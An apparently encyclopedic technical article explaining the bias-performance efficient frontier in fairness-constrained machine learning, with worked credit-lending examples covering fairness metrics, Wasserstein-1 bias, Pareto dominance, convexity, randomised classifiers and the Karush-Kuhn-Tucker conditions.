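# The bias-performance efficient frontier in fairness-constrained machine learning

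## Loss, bias and the idea of an efficient frontier

Fairness-constrained machine learning fits predictive models while limiting how differently they treat groups of people, such as men and women or members of different races. The limit usually makes the models somewhat less accurate. A bank that wants its credit model to approve two groups at more similar rates will often get a model that predicts repayment a little less well. A model is on the bias-performance efficient frontier if no other model in the chosen set is less biased without being less accurate, or more accurate without being more biased. The idea comes from portfolio theory, and researchers at Discover Financial Services, a US lender, developed much of the version that concerns bias.

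### A lender's model and its loss

For example, a lender scoring loan applicants records each applicant's features $x$, such as income, existing debt and payment history, and later learns the outcome $Y$, which is 1 if the person repays and 0 if not. The model is a function $f(x;\theta)$ that turns the features into a score between 0 and 1, which estimates the probability of repayment. The parameters $\theta$ are the numbers that training adjusts, such as the weights on the features in logistic regression. A neural network may have millions of them. The model family is the set of models given by all permitted values of $\theta$, and the lender can choose any model in it.

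A loss function measures how bad a prediction is. For a score $s$ and an outcome $y$, squared error is $(y-s)^2$, and cross-entropy, which logistic regression minimises, is $-y\log s-(1-y)\log(1-s)$. If an applicant with a score of 0.8 repays ($y=1$), these are 0.04 and 0.22. If the same applicant defaults ($y=0$), they are 0.64 and 1.61. Squared error can't exceed 1 here, but cross-entropy grows without limit as the score approaches the wrong outcome. The error rate is a cruder measure based only on decisions. The lender picks a cut-off $t$, approves everyone who scores above it, and calculates the share of applicants for whom the decision and outcome disagree. $L(\theta)$ is the average of the chosen measure over the population, and lower is better.

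### Three definitions of equal treatment

The protected attribute $G$ is 1 for the group that the law or the lender's policy is meant to protect and 0 for everyone else. Suppose 1,000 people from each group apply for a loan, and 700 in group 0 and 500 in group 1 would repay it. The lender approves 620 people in group 0 (560 who would repay and 60 who would default) and 500 in group 1 (400 who would repay and 100 who would default).

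Statistical parity, also called demographic parity, requires equal approval rates:

$$P(\hat Y=1\mid G=0)=P(\hat Y=1\mid G=1),$$

where $\hat Y=1$ means approval. The rates here are 0.62 and 0.50, so the acceptance-rate gap is 0.12. Practitioners also use the ratio of the two rates, the adverse impact ratio, which is about 0.81.

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) proposed two criteria that take the outcome into account. Equal opportunity requires equal approval rates among the people who would repay: $P(\hat Y=1\mid Y=1,G=0)=P(\hat Y=1\mid Y=1,G=1)$. Equalised odds also requires equal approval rates among the people who would default. The lender above meets both criteria, because it approves 80% of good payers in each group (560 of 700, 400 of 500) and 20% of defaulters (60 of 300, 100 of 500). Its bias is therefore zero when measured by equalised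 odds and 12 percentage points when measured by statistical parity.

If the lender approves 50 more of the future defaulters in group 1, the acceptance-rate gap shrinks to 0.07. Equal opportunity still holds, but equalised odds fails, because the lender now approves 30% of defaulters in one group and 20% in the other. Hardt and colleagues raise a similar objection to statistical parity, that a lender can satisfy it by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other. They also object that parity can rule out a perfect predictor. A lender who knew who would repay would make no errors by approving 70% of group 0 and 50% of group 1, but the acceptance-rate gap would be 0.20.

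The size of the trade-off therefore depends on how bias is measured. Better prediction can eliminate bias as measured by equalised odds, but not as measured by statistical parity if repayment rates differ between the groups. *An Introduction to Artificial Intelligence* (Schmidt and Stephens, 2019), an article by two consultants on discrimination law, reports that credit assessments nonetheless tend to focus on statistical parity. Most work on the frontier does too.

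### From one cut-off to all of them

The gap in acceptance rates between groups depends on the cut-off, so parity at one cut-off doesn't guarantee parity at another. The people who build a credit model often don't know which cut-off will be used. Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues (2020), in *Wasserstein-based fairness interpretability framework for machine learning models*, report that financial institutions assess a score for bias before anyone has set a cut-off, and that some strategies use the score itself rather than a yes-or-no decision.

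The Wasserstein-1 bias deals with this by comparing whole distributions of scores. It is the smallest average distance that one group's scores would have to move to match the other group's distribution. Because scores are single numbers, matching people by rank, lowest with lowest and highest with highest, gives this minimum. For example, if four applicants in group 0 score 0.3, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9, and four in group 1 score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7, the moves are 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, and the bias is their average, 0.175.

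The acceptance-rate gaps for the same eight people lead to the same number:

| Cut-off between | Approved, group 0 | Approved, group 1 | Gap | Gap × width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0.2 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 and 0.3 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 0.25 | 0.025 |
| 0.3 and 0.4 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 and 0.6 | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 0.25 | 0.050 |
| 0.6 and 0.7 | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0.25 | 0.025 |
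| 0.7 and 0.8 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0.50 | 0.050 |
| 0.8 and 0.9 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0.25 | 0.025 |
| 0.9 and 1 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 0.175. A lender who checked only a cut-off of 0.35 would find perfect parity, but if the lender later raised the cut-off to 0.75, they would approve half of one group and nobody from the other.

The agreement is no accident of the example. Let $F_k(t)$ be the share of group $k$ with scores at or below $t$, and draw the two curves $F_0$ and $F_1$ on one graph. Slice the area between them horizontally and each slice is the difference between two scores of equal rank, so the total is the Wasserstein-1 distance. Slice it vertically and each slice is $|F_0(t)-F_1(t)|$. Since the approval rate at cut-off $t$ is $1-F_k(t)$, that is the acceptance-rate gap at $t$. It is the same area both times:

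$$W_1=\int_0^1 |F_0(t)-F_1(t)|\,dt .$$

Scores run from 0 to 1, so the integral equals the expected gap at a cut-off drawn uniformly at random. *Wasserstein Fair Classification* (Jiang, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2019) proves this and gives a second interpretation of the bias. Moving a score from 0.7 to 0.9 changes a decision only if the cut-off lies between those values, which has probability 0.2. The bias is therefore also the share of decisions in one group that would change, on average over cut-offs, if that group's scores were shifted to match the other's.

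When the Wasserstein-1 bias is zero, the two distributions coincide and parity holds at every cut-off. Jiang and colleagues call this strong demographic parity. Few useful models meet this condition. *Testing Fairness with Utility Tradeoffs* (2025) relaxes it on the ground that absolute fairness is nearly always impossible when a model must also be useful.

The measure gives equal weight to every cut-off, including ones no lender would use. Franks and Miroshnikov (2025), in *Explainable post-training bias mitigation with distribution-based fairness metrics*, point out that developers often have some idea of which cut-offs are likely, and they generalise the average to give those cut-offs more weight. The measure also depends on the scale of the scores. Halving every score in the example halves the bias to 0.0875, even though a lender who also halves the cut-off approves exactly the same people.

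Whether that second property is a defect depends on how the lender uses the scores. Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Model-agnostic bias mitigation methods with regressor distribution control for Wasserstein-based fairness metrics*, count it as an advantage when the loss also depends on the scores' actual values. Shrinking good probability estimates towards zero lowers the Wasserstein-1 bias but raises the cross-entropy, so the drop in performance is visible. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, the largest gap at any single cut-off, would not change. A measure that depends only on rank seems the better choice for a lender who uses only the ranking of applicants.

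### Why deleting the protected attribute does not remove bias

Hardt and colleagues reject "fairness through unawareness", the remedy of keeping $G$ out of the model, because other features, called proxies, can encode the attribute redundantly. A postcode or work history, for example, may predict race or sex well enough for a model to separate the groups without receiving the label.

Miroshnikov and colleagues (2020) give an example with a single feature that follows a bell curve in each group. The spread is about 2.2 in both groups, but the mean is 5 in group 0 and 4 in group 1. The chance of the favourable outcome depends only on the feature and rises with it, yet the outcome occurs at a rate of 0.50 in group 0 and 0.36 in group 1. A logistic regression fitted to the feature alone violates statistical parity, equal opportunity and equalised odds at every cut-off strictly between 0 and 1.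 The true probabilities are higher in group 0 at every rank, so their Wasserstein-1 bias is the difference between the two group means, 0.14.

Lenders often have to leave the attribute out because US fair-lending law bars its use in scoring. In the credit reviews that Schmidt and Stephens describe, developers build the model without race, ethnicity or sex, and reviewers receive those fields afterwards to test for disparate impact. A lender that doesn't hold the data may estimate group membership from surname and address for the test. The ban rules out some otherwise simple remedies, including the one Hardt and colleagues propose, which sets different cut-offs for different groups and so requires knowing each applicant's group at the moment of decision. Lenders are left to search among models that use only the permitted features.

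### Dominance and the frontier

Write $B(\theta)$ for the bias of the model with parameters $\theta$, by whichever measure the lender has adopted. Every model in the family then has two numbers, $B$ and $L$, and becomes a point on a plane. Suppose a lender has fitted four models:

- model 1, with bias 0.14 and loss 0.40
- model 2, with bias 0.09 and loss 0.41
- model 3, with bias 0.10 and loss 0.44
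- model 4, with bias 0.03 and loss 0.46

Model 2 has less bias and less loss than model 3, so there is no reason to use model 3. Model 2 dominates model 3 in the Pareto sense, which means that it is at least as good on both measures and strictly better on at least one. Among models 1, 2 and 4, less bias always comes with more loss, so none dominates another, and the three form the efficient frontier of this family. *Pareto Efficient Fairness in Supervised Learning* (2021) applies the same test to a classifier's training loss and its fairness measure, counting a model as efficient if no other feasible model dominates it.

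Dominated models are common. In *Fair Bayesian Optimization* (2020), Perrone, Donini and colleagues trained many models to predict whether offenders would reoffend, varying only the hyperparameters, the settings that govern training. Models with about the same accuracy had very different levels of unfairness. Among their random forests, a drop in accuracy from 0.69 to 0.67 could reduce unfairness from 0.13 to 0.04. Schmidt and Stephens describe a similar trade-off in a hypothetical credit example, where a different split on a credit score lowers accuracy from 75% to 73% and raises the adverse impact ratio from 0.65 to 0.79. Increasing fairness necessarily lowers accuracy only along the frontier, so a lender whose model lies off it can improve both.

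The term "efficient frontier" goes back to Harry Markowitz's 1952 work on choosing investment portfolios. Markowitz described each portfolio by its expected return and the variance of that return, a measure of risk. A portfolio is efficient if no other offers a higher expected return for the same or lower variance, and investors should choose among the efficient ones according to how much risk they can tolerate. In the fairness version, bias replaces variance and predictive performance replaces return. Miroshnikov and colleagues (2021) plot performance as minus the loss, so that higher is better, as on an investor's chart. The analogy is weaker in one respect, because an investor bears both the risk and the return, whereas in lending the lender bears the loss and the applicants bear most of the bias. This is one reason to doubt that the lender's own preferences should determine which efficient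 model is used.

Miroshnikov and colleagues (2021) credit four earlier works for the step from portfolios to bias mitigation, though the four take different approaches. Schmidt and Stephens look for less discriminatory models that predict about as well, which follows the logic of the frontier, but they don't build one. A 2021 work by Schmidt and others samples hyperparameters at random and builds a frontier from the results. In *What is Fair?*, Balashankar, Lees and colleagues (2019) apply Pareto efficiency to the accuracy for each group instead of to performance and bias. In their synthetic example, strict equality gives both groups an accuracy of 0.60, while the point they prefer gives 0.71 and 0.63, which is better for both groups but less equal. Where a law or policy already fixes the acceptable level of unfairness, Perrone and colleagues regard tracing the whole frontier as wasted effort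 and search only for the most accurate model within that limit.

A bias budget, $b$, is the largest bias a model may have. The frontier function, $V(b)$, is the lowest loss that a model in the family can attain with bias at most $b$. For the four models above, $V(0.10)=0.41$ and $V(0.05)=0.46$, and no model meets a budget of 0.02. A lender without a fixed budget can instead add weighted bias to the loss, giving $L+\omega B$. The penalty weight $\omega\ge 0$ is the amount of loss considered equivalent to one unit of bias.

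## Defining the frontier with a bias budget

Franks and Miroshnikov define the frontier through a series of minimisation problems, one for each bias budget. Let $\Theta$ be the set of permitted parameter values. For a budget $b\ge 0$, keep only the models that respect it, $\Theta_b=\{\theta\in\Theta: B(\theta)\le b\}$, and look among them for one with the lowest loss. Varying $b$ then traces out the frontier. In symbols, the frontier function is

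$$V(b)=\inf_{\theta\in\Theta,\;B(\theta)\le b}L(\theta),$$

where the infimum is simply the minimum if some model attains it.

For example, suppose a lender's scores $p(x)$ are the true repayment probabilities. They run from 0.35 to 0.85, with an average of 0.6 and a variance of 0.02. The two groups are equally large, and group 0 scores 0.10 higher than group 1 at every rank, so the Wasserstein-1 bias is 0.10. The lender creates a family of models by shrinking every score towards the average:

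$$f_\theta(x)=0.6+\theta\,(p(x)-0.6),\qquad 0\le\theta\le 1.$$

At $\theta=1$ the scores are the original ones, and at $\theta=0$ everybody scores 0.6. Shrinking all distances between scores by a factor $\theta$ shrinks the bias by the same factor, so $B(\theta)=0.10\,\theta$. The squared-error loss is $L(\theta)=0.22+0.02(1-\theta)^2$. The 0.22 is the error that remains even when the probabilities are exactly right, and the rest is the average squared distance between the shrunken score and the true probability. A budget of $b$ allows $\theta$ up to $10b$, and the loss falls as $\theta$ rises, so

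$$V(b)=0.22+0.02\,(1-10b)^2\ \text{ for } 0\le b\le 0.10,\qquad V(b)=0.22\ \text{ for } b>0.10.$$

Halving the bias costs 0.005 in loss, and removing it altogether costs 0.02.

### The shape of the frontier function

$V$ never rises as the budget grows. A model with bias of at most 0.05 also has bias of at most 0.08, so every model available under the smaller budget is also available under the larger one, and the best model under the larger budget is at least as good.

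$V$ stops falling once the budget reaches the bias of the unconstrained model, the one the lender would choose by loss alone. In the example, that happens at 0.10. If several models tie for the lowest loss, the flat part begins at the smallest bias among them. A budget is binding if relaxing it would lower the loss, so any budget in the flat part is slack.

If the budget $b$ is smaller than the smallest bias in the family, no model meets it and $V(b)$ is undefined. The shrinking family includes a constant score, which treats everyone alike, so its $V$ is defined down to $b = 0$. The four fitted models in the previous section don't include a constant score, and their $V$ is defined only from $b = 0.03$ upward.

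Models may also approach the minimum without reaching it. If a single feature separates the people who repay from those who default, the cross-entropy of a logistic regression falls towards zero as the weight on that feature grows, but it doesn't reach zero at any finite weight. Miroshnikov and colleagues (2021) note that the frontier may therefore contain no point that a model attains, although some models come arbitrarily close to it. This can't happen if the parameter set is closed and bounded and both measures vary continuously with the parameters. The problem matters more for proofs than for lending, since a lender can accept a loss negligibly above the minimum.

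The graph of $V$ contains every undominated model, but it usually contains other points too. For the four fitted models it is a staircase, with a loss of 0.46 from a budget of 0.03, 0.41 from 0.09 and 0.40 from 0.14, and only the left end of each step is efficient. The minimisation problem can also have a dominated model as a solution when losses tie. If the lender fitted a fifth model with loss 0.41 and bias 0.11, then under a budget of 0.12 it would solve the problem just as well as model 2, which has the same loss and a bias of only 0.09. The lender should therefore take the least biased of the tied models. *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (2026), however, counts a classifier as dominated only if another is strictly better on both measures, which would leave the fifth model on the frontier.

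### When the frontier is convex

In the shrinking family, the first 0.05 of bias reduction raises the loss by 0.005, and the next 0.05 raises it by 0.015. When $V$ is convex, each further cut in bias raises the loss by at least as much as an equal cut before it. Convexity also determines how well a penalty can replace a budget, as the next two sections explain.

$V$ is convex whenever $L$, $B$ and the parameter set are. To prove it, take two budgets $b_0$ and $b_1$ that some model can meet, and any small $\varepsilon>0$. Choose $\theta_0$ and $\theta_1$ with $B(\theta_i)\le b_i$ and $L(\theta_i)\le V(b_i)+\varepsilon$. For a weight $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, the mixture $\theta_\alpha=(1-\alpha)\theta_0+\alpha\theta_1$ belongs to $\Theta$ because the parameter set is convex. Since $B$ is convex,

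$$B(\theta_\alpha)\le(1-\alpha)b_0+\alpha b_1,$$

so the mixture meets the intermediate budget. Since $L$ is convex too,

$$V\big((1-\alpha)b_0+\alpha b_1\big)\le L(\theta_\alpha)\le(1-\alpha)V(b_0)+\alpha V(b_1)+\varepsilon .$$

Because this holds for every $\varepsilon > 0$, it also holds without the $\varepsilon$. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025) uses the same mixing argument for a frontier whose axes are the losses of two groups.

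If $L$ is strictly convex, at most one model can have the lowest loss under a given budget. If two different models tied, the model halfway between them would also meet the budget and would have a lower loss, so neither could have had the lowest. *Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026) applies the same argument to group losses to show that the strict and lenient notions of dominance agree when those losses are strictly convex.

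The cross-entropy of a logistic regression is convex in its weights, but the Wasserstein-1 bias need not be, even for the simplest models. Take two yes-or-no features, coded 1 and 0. In group 0, half the applicants have both features and half have neither. In group 1, half have only the first feature and half have only the second. A score equal to either feature is 1 for half of each group and 0 for the other half, so its bias is zero. But the average of these two scores is 0 or 1 in group 0 and always 0.5 in group 1, which gives a bias of 0.5, whereas convexity would require it to be zero.

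A cruder measure, the absolute difference between the groups' average scores, avoids the problem because it is convex for scores that are linear in the parameters. But it is zero for all three models here, so it misses the disparity that the Wasserstein-1 bias detects. For most models of interest, including neural networks and tree ensembles, the loss isn't convex in the parameters either, and Franks and Miroshnikov treat the whole problem as non-convex in general. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a particular $V$ may still be convex.

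### Menon and Williamson's frontier and randomised decisions

A lender can also get a convex frontier by randomising. Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, consider every classifier that approves an applicant with features $x$ with some probability $f(x)$ between 0 and 1. They measure fairness by how badly the decisions predict group membership. The lender in the previous section approved 62% of group 0 and 50% of group 1. An observer who guessed that approved applicants belong to group 0 and refused ones to group 1 would be wrong for 38% of group 0 and 50% of group 1, an average error of 44%. In general, an acceptance-rate gap of $b$ corresponds to an average error of $(1-b)/2$, so at perfect parity the error is 50%, the same as random guessing.

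Their "fairness frontier" $F(\tau)$ is the extra loss of the best classifier with fairness at least $\tau$, compared with the unconstrained one. They measure fairness as the lower of the observer's error and the error from reversing the observer's guesses, because otherwise a classifier could look fair by favouring the opposite group. $F$ rises with $\tau$ and $V$ falls with $b$, but both describe the same trade-offs. With this fairness measure, $F\big((1-b)/2\big)$ equals $V(b)$ minus the unconstrained loss.

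When the features take finitely many values, each point on this frontier is the solution of a linear programme, a problem with a linear objective and linear constraints that standard software solves exactly. Suppose that a lender sees only three credit profiles and that the groups are equally large:

| Profile | Share of group 0 | Share of group 1 | Probability of repayment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
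| Middling | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Weak | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The unknowns are the three approval probabilities $f_S$, $f_M$ and $f_W$. Refusing everyone would give an error rate of 0.58, the overall repayment rate. Approving a profile removes the errors on its good payers and adds errors on its defaulters, so the problem is to minimise

$$0.58-0.32f_S-0.05f_M+0.21f_W\quad\text{subject to}\quad|0.2f_S+0.1f_M-0.3f_W|\le b$$

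with each probability between 0 and 1. The table compares the solutions with the best that the lender can do if it must treat everybody with the same profile alike.

| Budget | Lowest error, fixed decisions | Lowest error, randomised | Randomised rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.42 | 0.40 | Strong, and two thirds of weak |
| 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.33 | Strong, and one third of weak |
| 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.26 | Strong only |
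| 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.21 | Strong and middling |

$V$ is convex if the lender can randomise decisions, but with deterministic decisions there are only eight possible rules and $V$ is a step function, which is not convex. Starting from a gap of 0.30, the lender adds the least error by rejecting middling applicants, which raises error by 0.5 per unit of reduction in the gap. This works only until the gap reaches 0.20. To reduce it further, the lender must admit weak applicants, which raises error by 0.7 per unit.

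Menon and Williamson prove that the curve is convex in general. If a lender applies one randomised classifier to a random share of applicants and another to the rest, its error rate and both approval rates are weighted averages of the two classifiers' rates. The mixture therefore meets the weighted average of the two bias budgets, with a loss no greater than the weighted average of the two losses. The argument holds even with infinitely many feature values, but it requires a fairness measure that averages in this way. They warn that it fails for the ratio of approval rates. A requirement that the ratio be at least 0.8 is still linear in $f$, so the problem for any one required ratio remains a linear programme, but the curve as a function of the required ratio need not be convex.

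The same method works for whole scoring models. If the lender picks one of two models by coin toss for each applicant, each group's score distribution is the average of its distributions under the two models, and the area between the groups' curves can't exceed the average of the two models' areas. In the example with two yes-or-no features, tossing a coin keeps the Wasserstein-1 bias at zero, while averaging the two models' scores raises it to 0.5.

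However, randomising is hard to recommend to a real lender. In the example, the lender would treat two people with identical weak records differently purely by chance. Franks and Miroshnikov note that US lenders must tell refused applicants which factors counted against them, and a random draw would be a poor explanation. For such lenders, the randomised curve is better treated as a bound on what fixed decisions can achieve.

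Menon and Williamson also show how the flat part of the frontier depends on the data. In one illustration, applicants are spread evenly along a line from −1 to 1. Those above 0 have the favourable outcome, and those above some point $t$ belong to one of the two groups. If $t=0$, the perfect classifier approves all of one group and none of the other, a gap of 1. If $t=0.5$, the gap is two thirds, and any budget larger than that doesn't reduce performance. The flat part is longer when the features that predict the outcome are less predictive of the group. The sloped part of the frontier is straight in this illustration, but it curves if the probability of the favourable outcome rises smoothly with an applicant's position instead of jumping at 0.

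### A definition through the boundary

Miroshnikov and colleagues (2021) define the frontier without a budget. They plot the bias and performance of every model in the family and consider the boundary of the resulting set, assuming that the parameter set is connected and that both measures vary continuously. A boundary point belongs to the frontier if no point with the same performance has less bias and no point with the same bias has better performance. Limits of attainable points also count, which covers minima that no model attains.

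Comparing only points with equal bias or equal performance is weaker than testing for dominance. Consider a family with a parameter $t$ between 0 and 1 in which loss and bias both equal $t$. The model at $t=0$ has no loss and no bias, so it dominates all the others. It is therefore the optimum under the budget definition, with $V(b)=0$ for every $b$. In the bias-loss plane, the family is a diagonal line, and every point on it is a boundary point. Each point also passes both equal-value tests, because no other model has the same bias or the same loss. As worded, the 2021 definition appears to admit the whole line, including the model with a loss and bias of 1.

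The same problem can occur in families that don't form a thin line. A family with two parameters might fill the triangle with corners at $(0,0)$, $(0.2,0)$ and $(1,1)$, where the first coordinate is bias and the second is loss. The corner at $(1,1)$ is the worst point on both measures, but it still meets the definition because no other point has a bias of 1 or a loss of 1. Requiring that no other point in the set, limits included, be at least as good on both measures would fix this. That seems to be the intended meaning, since the definition is introduced as a form of Pareto optimality. The 2025 definition avoids the problem because a budget of $b$ allows all models with less bias, not just those with bias equal to $b$.

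For a finite collection of models, Miroshnikov and colleagues suggest drawing the edge of the convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains all the points. The straight segments between models show trade-offs that the lender can reach only by randomising. However, the hull can slightly overstate the lowest error that randomising can achieve. With the three credit profiles, the hull of the eight fixed rules gives an error of 0.42 at zero bias, but the linear programme gives 0.40 by mixing a rule that favours group 0 with one that favours group 1, so that their biases cancel. The hull misses this solution because it is drawn from absolute gaps, which don't show the direction of each bias.

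Economists use the similar term "fairness-accuracy frontier" for a different set of models. In *Algorithm Design*, Liang, Lu and Mu (2021) define it as the points that are optimal under at least one of a broad range of preferences over fairness and accuracy, where accuracy is measured separately for each group. Suppose one model errs for 20% of group 0 and 30% of group 1, and another errs for 31% of both. The second is less accurate for both groups but has equal error rates. As *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) explains, a policymaker who values fairness may choose such a model even though it is Pareto dominated in accuracy. The same model is undominated when the axes are overall loss and the gap in error rates, so whether a model is dominated depends on the axes.

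### Exactly this much bias, or at most this much

The difference between "equal to $b$" and "at most $b$" also affects how to read a plotted curve. Suppose the lender in the first example lets $\theta$ go up to 1.5, so that the scores exaggerate the differences between applicants. The least loss at a bias of exactly $b$ is then $0.22+0.02(1-10b)^2$ over the whole range. It falls to 0.22 at a bias of 0.10 and rises to 0.225 at 0.15. $V$ stays at 0.22 for budgets above 0.10, because a lender with a budget of 0.15 can still choose a bias of 0.10.

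Cen, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints*, plot both curves side by side. Their formula gives the least loss possible at an exact fairness gap. This loss first falls and then rises as the gap grows. For the budget version, they take the lowest loss at any gap up to the budget, so the curve never rises. To check the rising part of the first curve in simulations, they trained some models with a negative penalty weight, which rewards bias. Those models aren't worth deploying, since less biased ones with a lower loss exist.

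In families that aren't convex, the exact curve can be misleading at small biases too. Among the eight fixed rules for the three credit profiles, the best one with a gap of exactly 0.10 has an error rate of 0.47, while approving everybody has an error rate of only 0.42 and no gap. Laws and policies generally cap bias without requiring any particular amount of it, so the budget version fits a lender's problem.

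### Every frontier belongs to a family

$V$ depends on the family as well as the data. If one family contains another, the larger family's $V$ is at least as low at every budget. Franks and Miroshnikov distinguish three kinds of family by the stage at which the lender intervenes.

The lender can intervene during training, in which case $\theta$ stands for all the model's parameters. This is the largest of the three families for a given type of model, but the training algorithm has to be able to handle the bias term. That is difficult with gradient-boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees and often predict best on tabular data. Franks and Miroshnikov cite an extension of XGBoost, a popular implementation, that accepts fairness constraints only if they are averages of a per-applicant loss, which the Wasserstein-1 bias is not. A lender who switches to a more convenient type of model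 may end up with a worse frontier, because the whole family predicts less well.

In a family indexed by hyperparameters, the lender trains each candidate to minimise loss alone and then compares the results. This works with any model and any measure, but it requires retraining for every candidate. Because the training ignores bias, the candidates may differ little in bias, and Miroshnikov and colleagues (2021) warn that the frontier can be very narrow along the fairness axis.

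Post-processing starts from one trained model and varies only the adjustments to it. The shrinking family is one example. In another, the lender adjusts the same model by lowering every score in group 0 by 0.05 and raising every score in group 1 by 0.05. The two groups' score distributions then coincide, so the bias is zero. If group membership carries no information about repayment beyond what the features already give, the loss is $0.22+0.05^2=0.2225$. Removing all the bias therefore raises the loss by 0.0025, compared with 0.02 in the shrinking family. Applying a fraction of the shift gives the models in between, so this one-parameter family needs no further optimisation.

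US lenders may not use this adjustment because it depends on each applicant's group. Franks and Miroshnikov describe a version that projects the adjusted model onto the permitted features, but that version no longer guarantees zero bias. Legal limits like this shrink the family and raise $V$.

At the other extreme, Menon and Williamson minimise over all possible randomised classifiers, and stress that the resulting trade-off is inherent to the problem rather than to any technique. No decision rule that uses the same features can do better than their frontier. A lender who finds that no model in its own family is less biased at the same loss hasn't ruled out a better model outside that family. This matters legally because a US employer can lose a discrimination case if the other side shows that a less discriminatory model would have served as well. Cen and colleagues extrapolate frontiers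 from small models to large ones for use in such cases, and point out that a frontier traced with small models doesn't directly apply to a much larger one.

### Pairing a bias measure with a loss

Badly matched measures of bias and performance can spoil the frontier of any model family. Miroshnikov and colleagues (2021) call two measures compatible if an increasing transformation of the scores, such as halving them, changes both measures or neither. The Wasserstein-1 bias and squared error are compatible because both change. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance stays the same, because a transformation that preserves everyone's rank only moves the cut-off at which the largest gap occurs.

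One example is the family of all smooth, strictly increasing transformations of a single model. Every member has the same Kolmogorov-Smirnov bias, but an unbounded loss can be made arbitrarily large within the family, so accepting worse performance does not reduce bias. In the shrinking family, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov bias keeps its original value for every $\theta$ above 0 and drops to zero only when all scores are equal. The gradual trade-off between losses of 0.22 and 0.24 therefore reduces to two points, the original model and the constant score.

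How much this matters depends on the family. If its members also rank applicants differently, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov bias can vary, and minimising the loss at each budget will select the best-scaled version of each ranking, so the frontier may be usable.

The opposite mismatch does more damage. Suppose the lender keeps the Wasserstein-1 bias but measures performance by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen applicant who repays scores higher than one who defaults. Shrinking the scores leaves the AUC unchanged as long as $\theta$ is above 0, so the lender can bring the reported bias as close to zero as it likes. If it moves the cut-off to match, its decisions don't change either. Every model with $\theta$ above 0 is dominated by one with a smaller positive $\theta$, and the only efficient model is the constant score, which can't rank applicants.

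Franks and Miroshnikov describe a bias measure to pair with AUC. It averages the acceptance-rate gap over cut-offs drawn from the model's own scores instead of evenly between 0 and 1. When the scores are continuously distributed, this average equals the Wasserstein-1 distance computed after replacing each score with its percentile among all applicants, and shrinking the scores doesn't change it.

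## From the budget to a penalty: the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions

Most training software minimises a single number and cannot take a bias budget as input. Developers therefore tend to drop the budget and minimise the penalised objective $L+\omega B$. Franks and Miroshnikov make this substitution using the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker approach, in which William Karush (1939) and Harold Kuhn and Albert Tucker (1951) extended Lagrange's method of multipliers from equations to inequalities such as $B\le b$. A model that minimises the penalised objective always solves the budget problem for some budget, but a particular budget may have no penalty weight $\omega$ that leads to its solution.

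### The Lagrangian and the four conditions

For a budget $b$, the Lagrangian is the loss plus a charge on any bias above the budget:

$$\Lambda(\theta,\omega)=L(\theta)+\omega\,(B(\theta)-b),\qquad \omega\ge 0.$$

A model that is 0.01 over the budget has $0.01\,\omega$ added to its loss, and a model that is 0.01 under it has the same amount taken off. The Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions describe a model $\theta^*$ and a weight $\omega^*$ that fit together. Boyd, Vandenberghe and Nobel, in *Convex Optimization*, a set of lecture slides, list four:

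- Stationarity, $\nabla L(\theta^*)+\omega^*\nabla B(\theta^*)=0$. For any small change in the parameters, the change in loss and the weighted change in bias cancel out.
- Primal feasibility, $B(\theta^*)\le b$. The model respects the budget.
- Dual feasibility, $\omega^*\ge 0$. Extra bias never lowers the total.
- Complementary slackness, $\omega^*(B(\theta^*)-b)=0$. Either the model uses the whole budget or the weight is zero.

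The shrinking family from the previous section, in which the lender pulls every score towards the average, has $L(\theta)=0.22+0.02(1-\theta)^2$ and $B(\theta)=0.10\,\theta$. Stationarity gives $-0.04(1-\theta)+0.10\,\omega=0$, or $\omega=0.4(1-\theta)$. With a budget of 0.05, $\omega$ cannot be zero, because $\theta$ would then be 1 and the bias would be 0.10. Since $\omega$ is therefore positive, complementary slackness requires a bias of exactly 0.05, so $\theta=0.5$ and $\omega=0.2$.

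Now suppose the budget is 0.15. A positive $\omega$ would require a bias of 0.15 and hence $\theta=1.5$, which is outside the family and would also make $\omega$ equal to $-0.2$. So $\omega=0$, and the solution is the original model with its bias of 0.10.

Setting the gradient to zero can fail when the best parameter value lies at the edge of the permitted range, or when the bias measure has a kink, as the Wasserstein-1 bias often does at parity. *Lagrange Multipliers and KKT* (TTIC, 2026), a set of lecture notes from the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago, handles both cases by requiring instead that $\theta^*$ minimise the Lagrangian over the whole of $\Theta$. In the shrinking family with a budget of zero, for example, the solution $\theta=0$ is at the edge of the range. It minimises the Lagrangian for every $\omega$ of 0.4 or more, although the gradient there is zero only when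 $\omega=0.4$.

The term $-\omega b$ is the same for every model, so minimising the Lagrangian over $\theta$ is the same as minimising $L+\omega B$. This is why the budget $b$ does not appear in the penalised objective.

The budget still determines which weight is right. Any model within the budget has a Lagrangian no greater than its loss, so the minimum of the Lagrangian can't exceed $V(b)$, whatever the weight. Boyd and colleagues use this minimum as a lower bound on the constrained minimum. The correct weight maximizes the bound. With a budget of 0.05 in the shrinking family, the bound is $0.22+0.05\,\omega-0.125\,\omega^2$ for weights up to 0.4. It is 0.22375 at weights of 0.1 and 0.3, and it peaks at 0.2, where it equals $V(0.05)=0.225$. If the lender left out the constant, the minimum would rise until $\omega$ reached 0.4, and its peak would no longer identify the weight for this budget.

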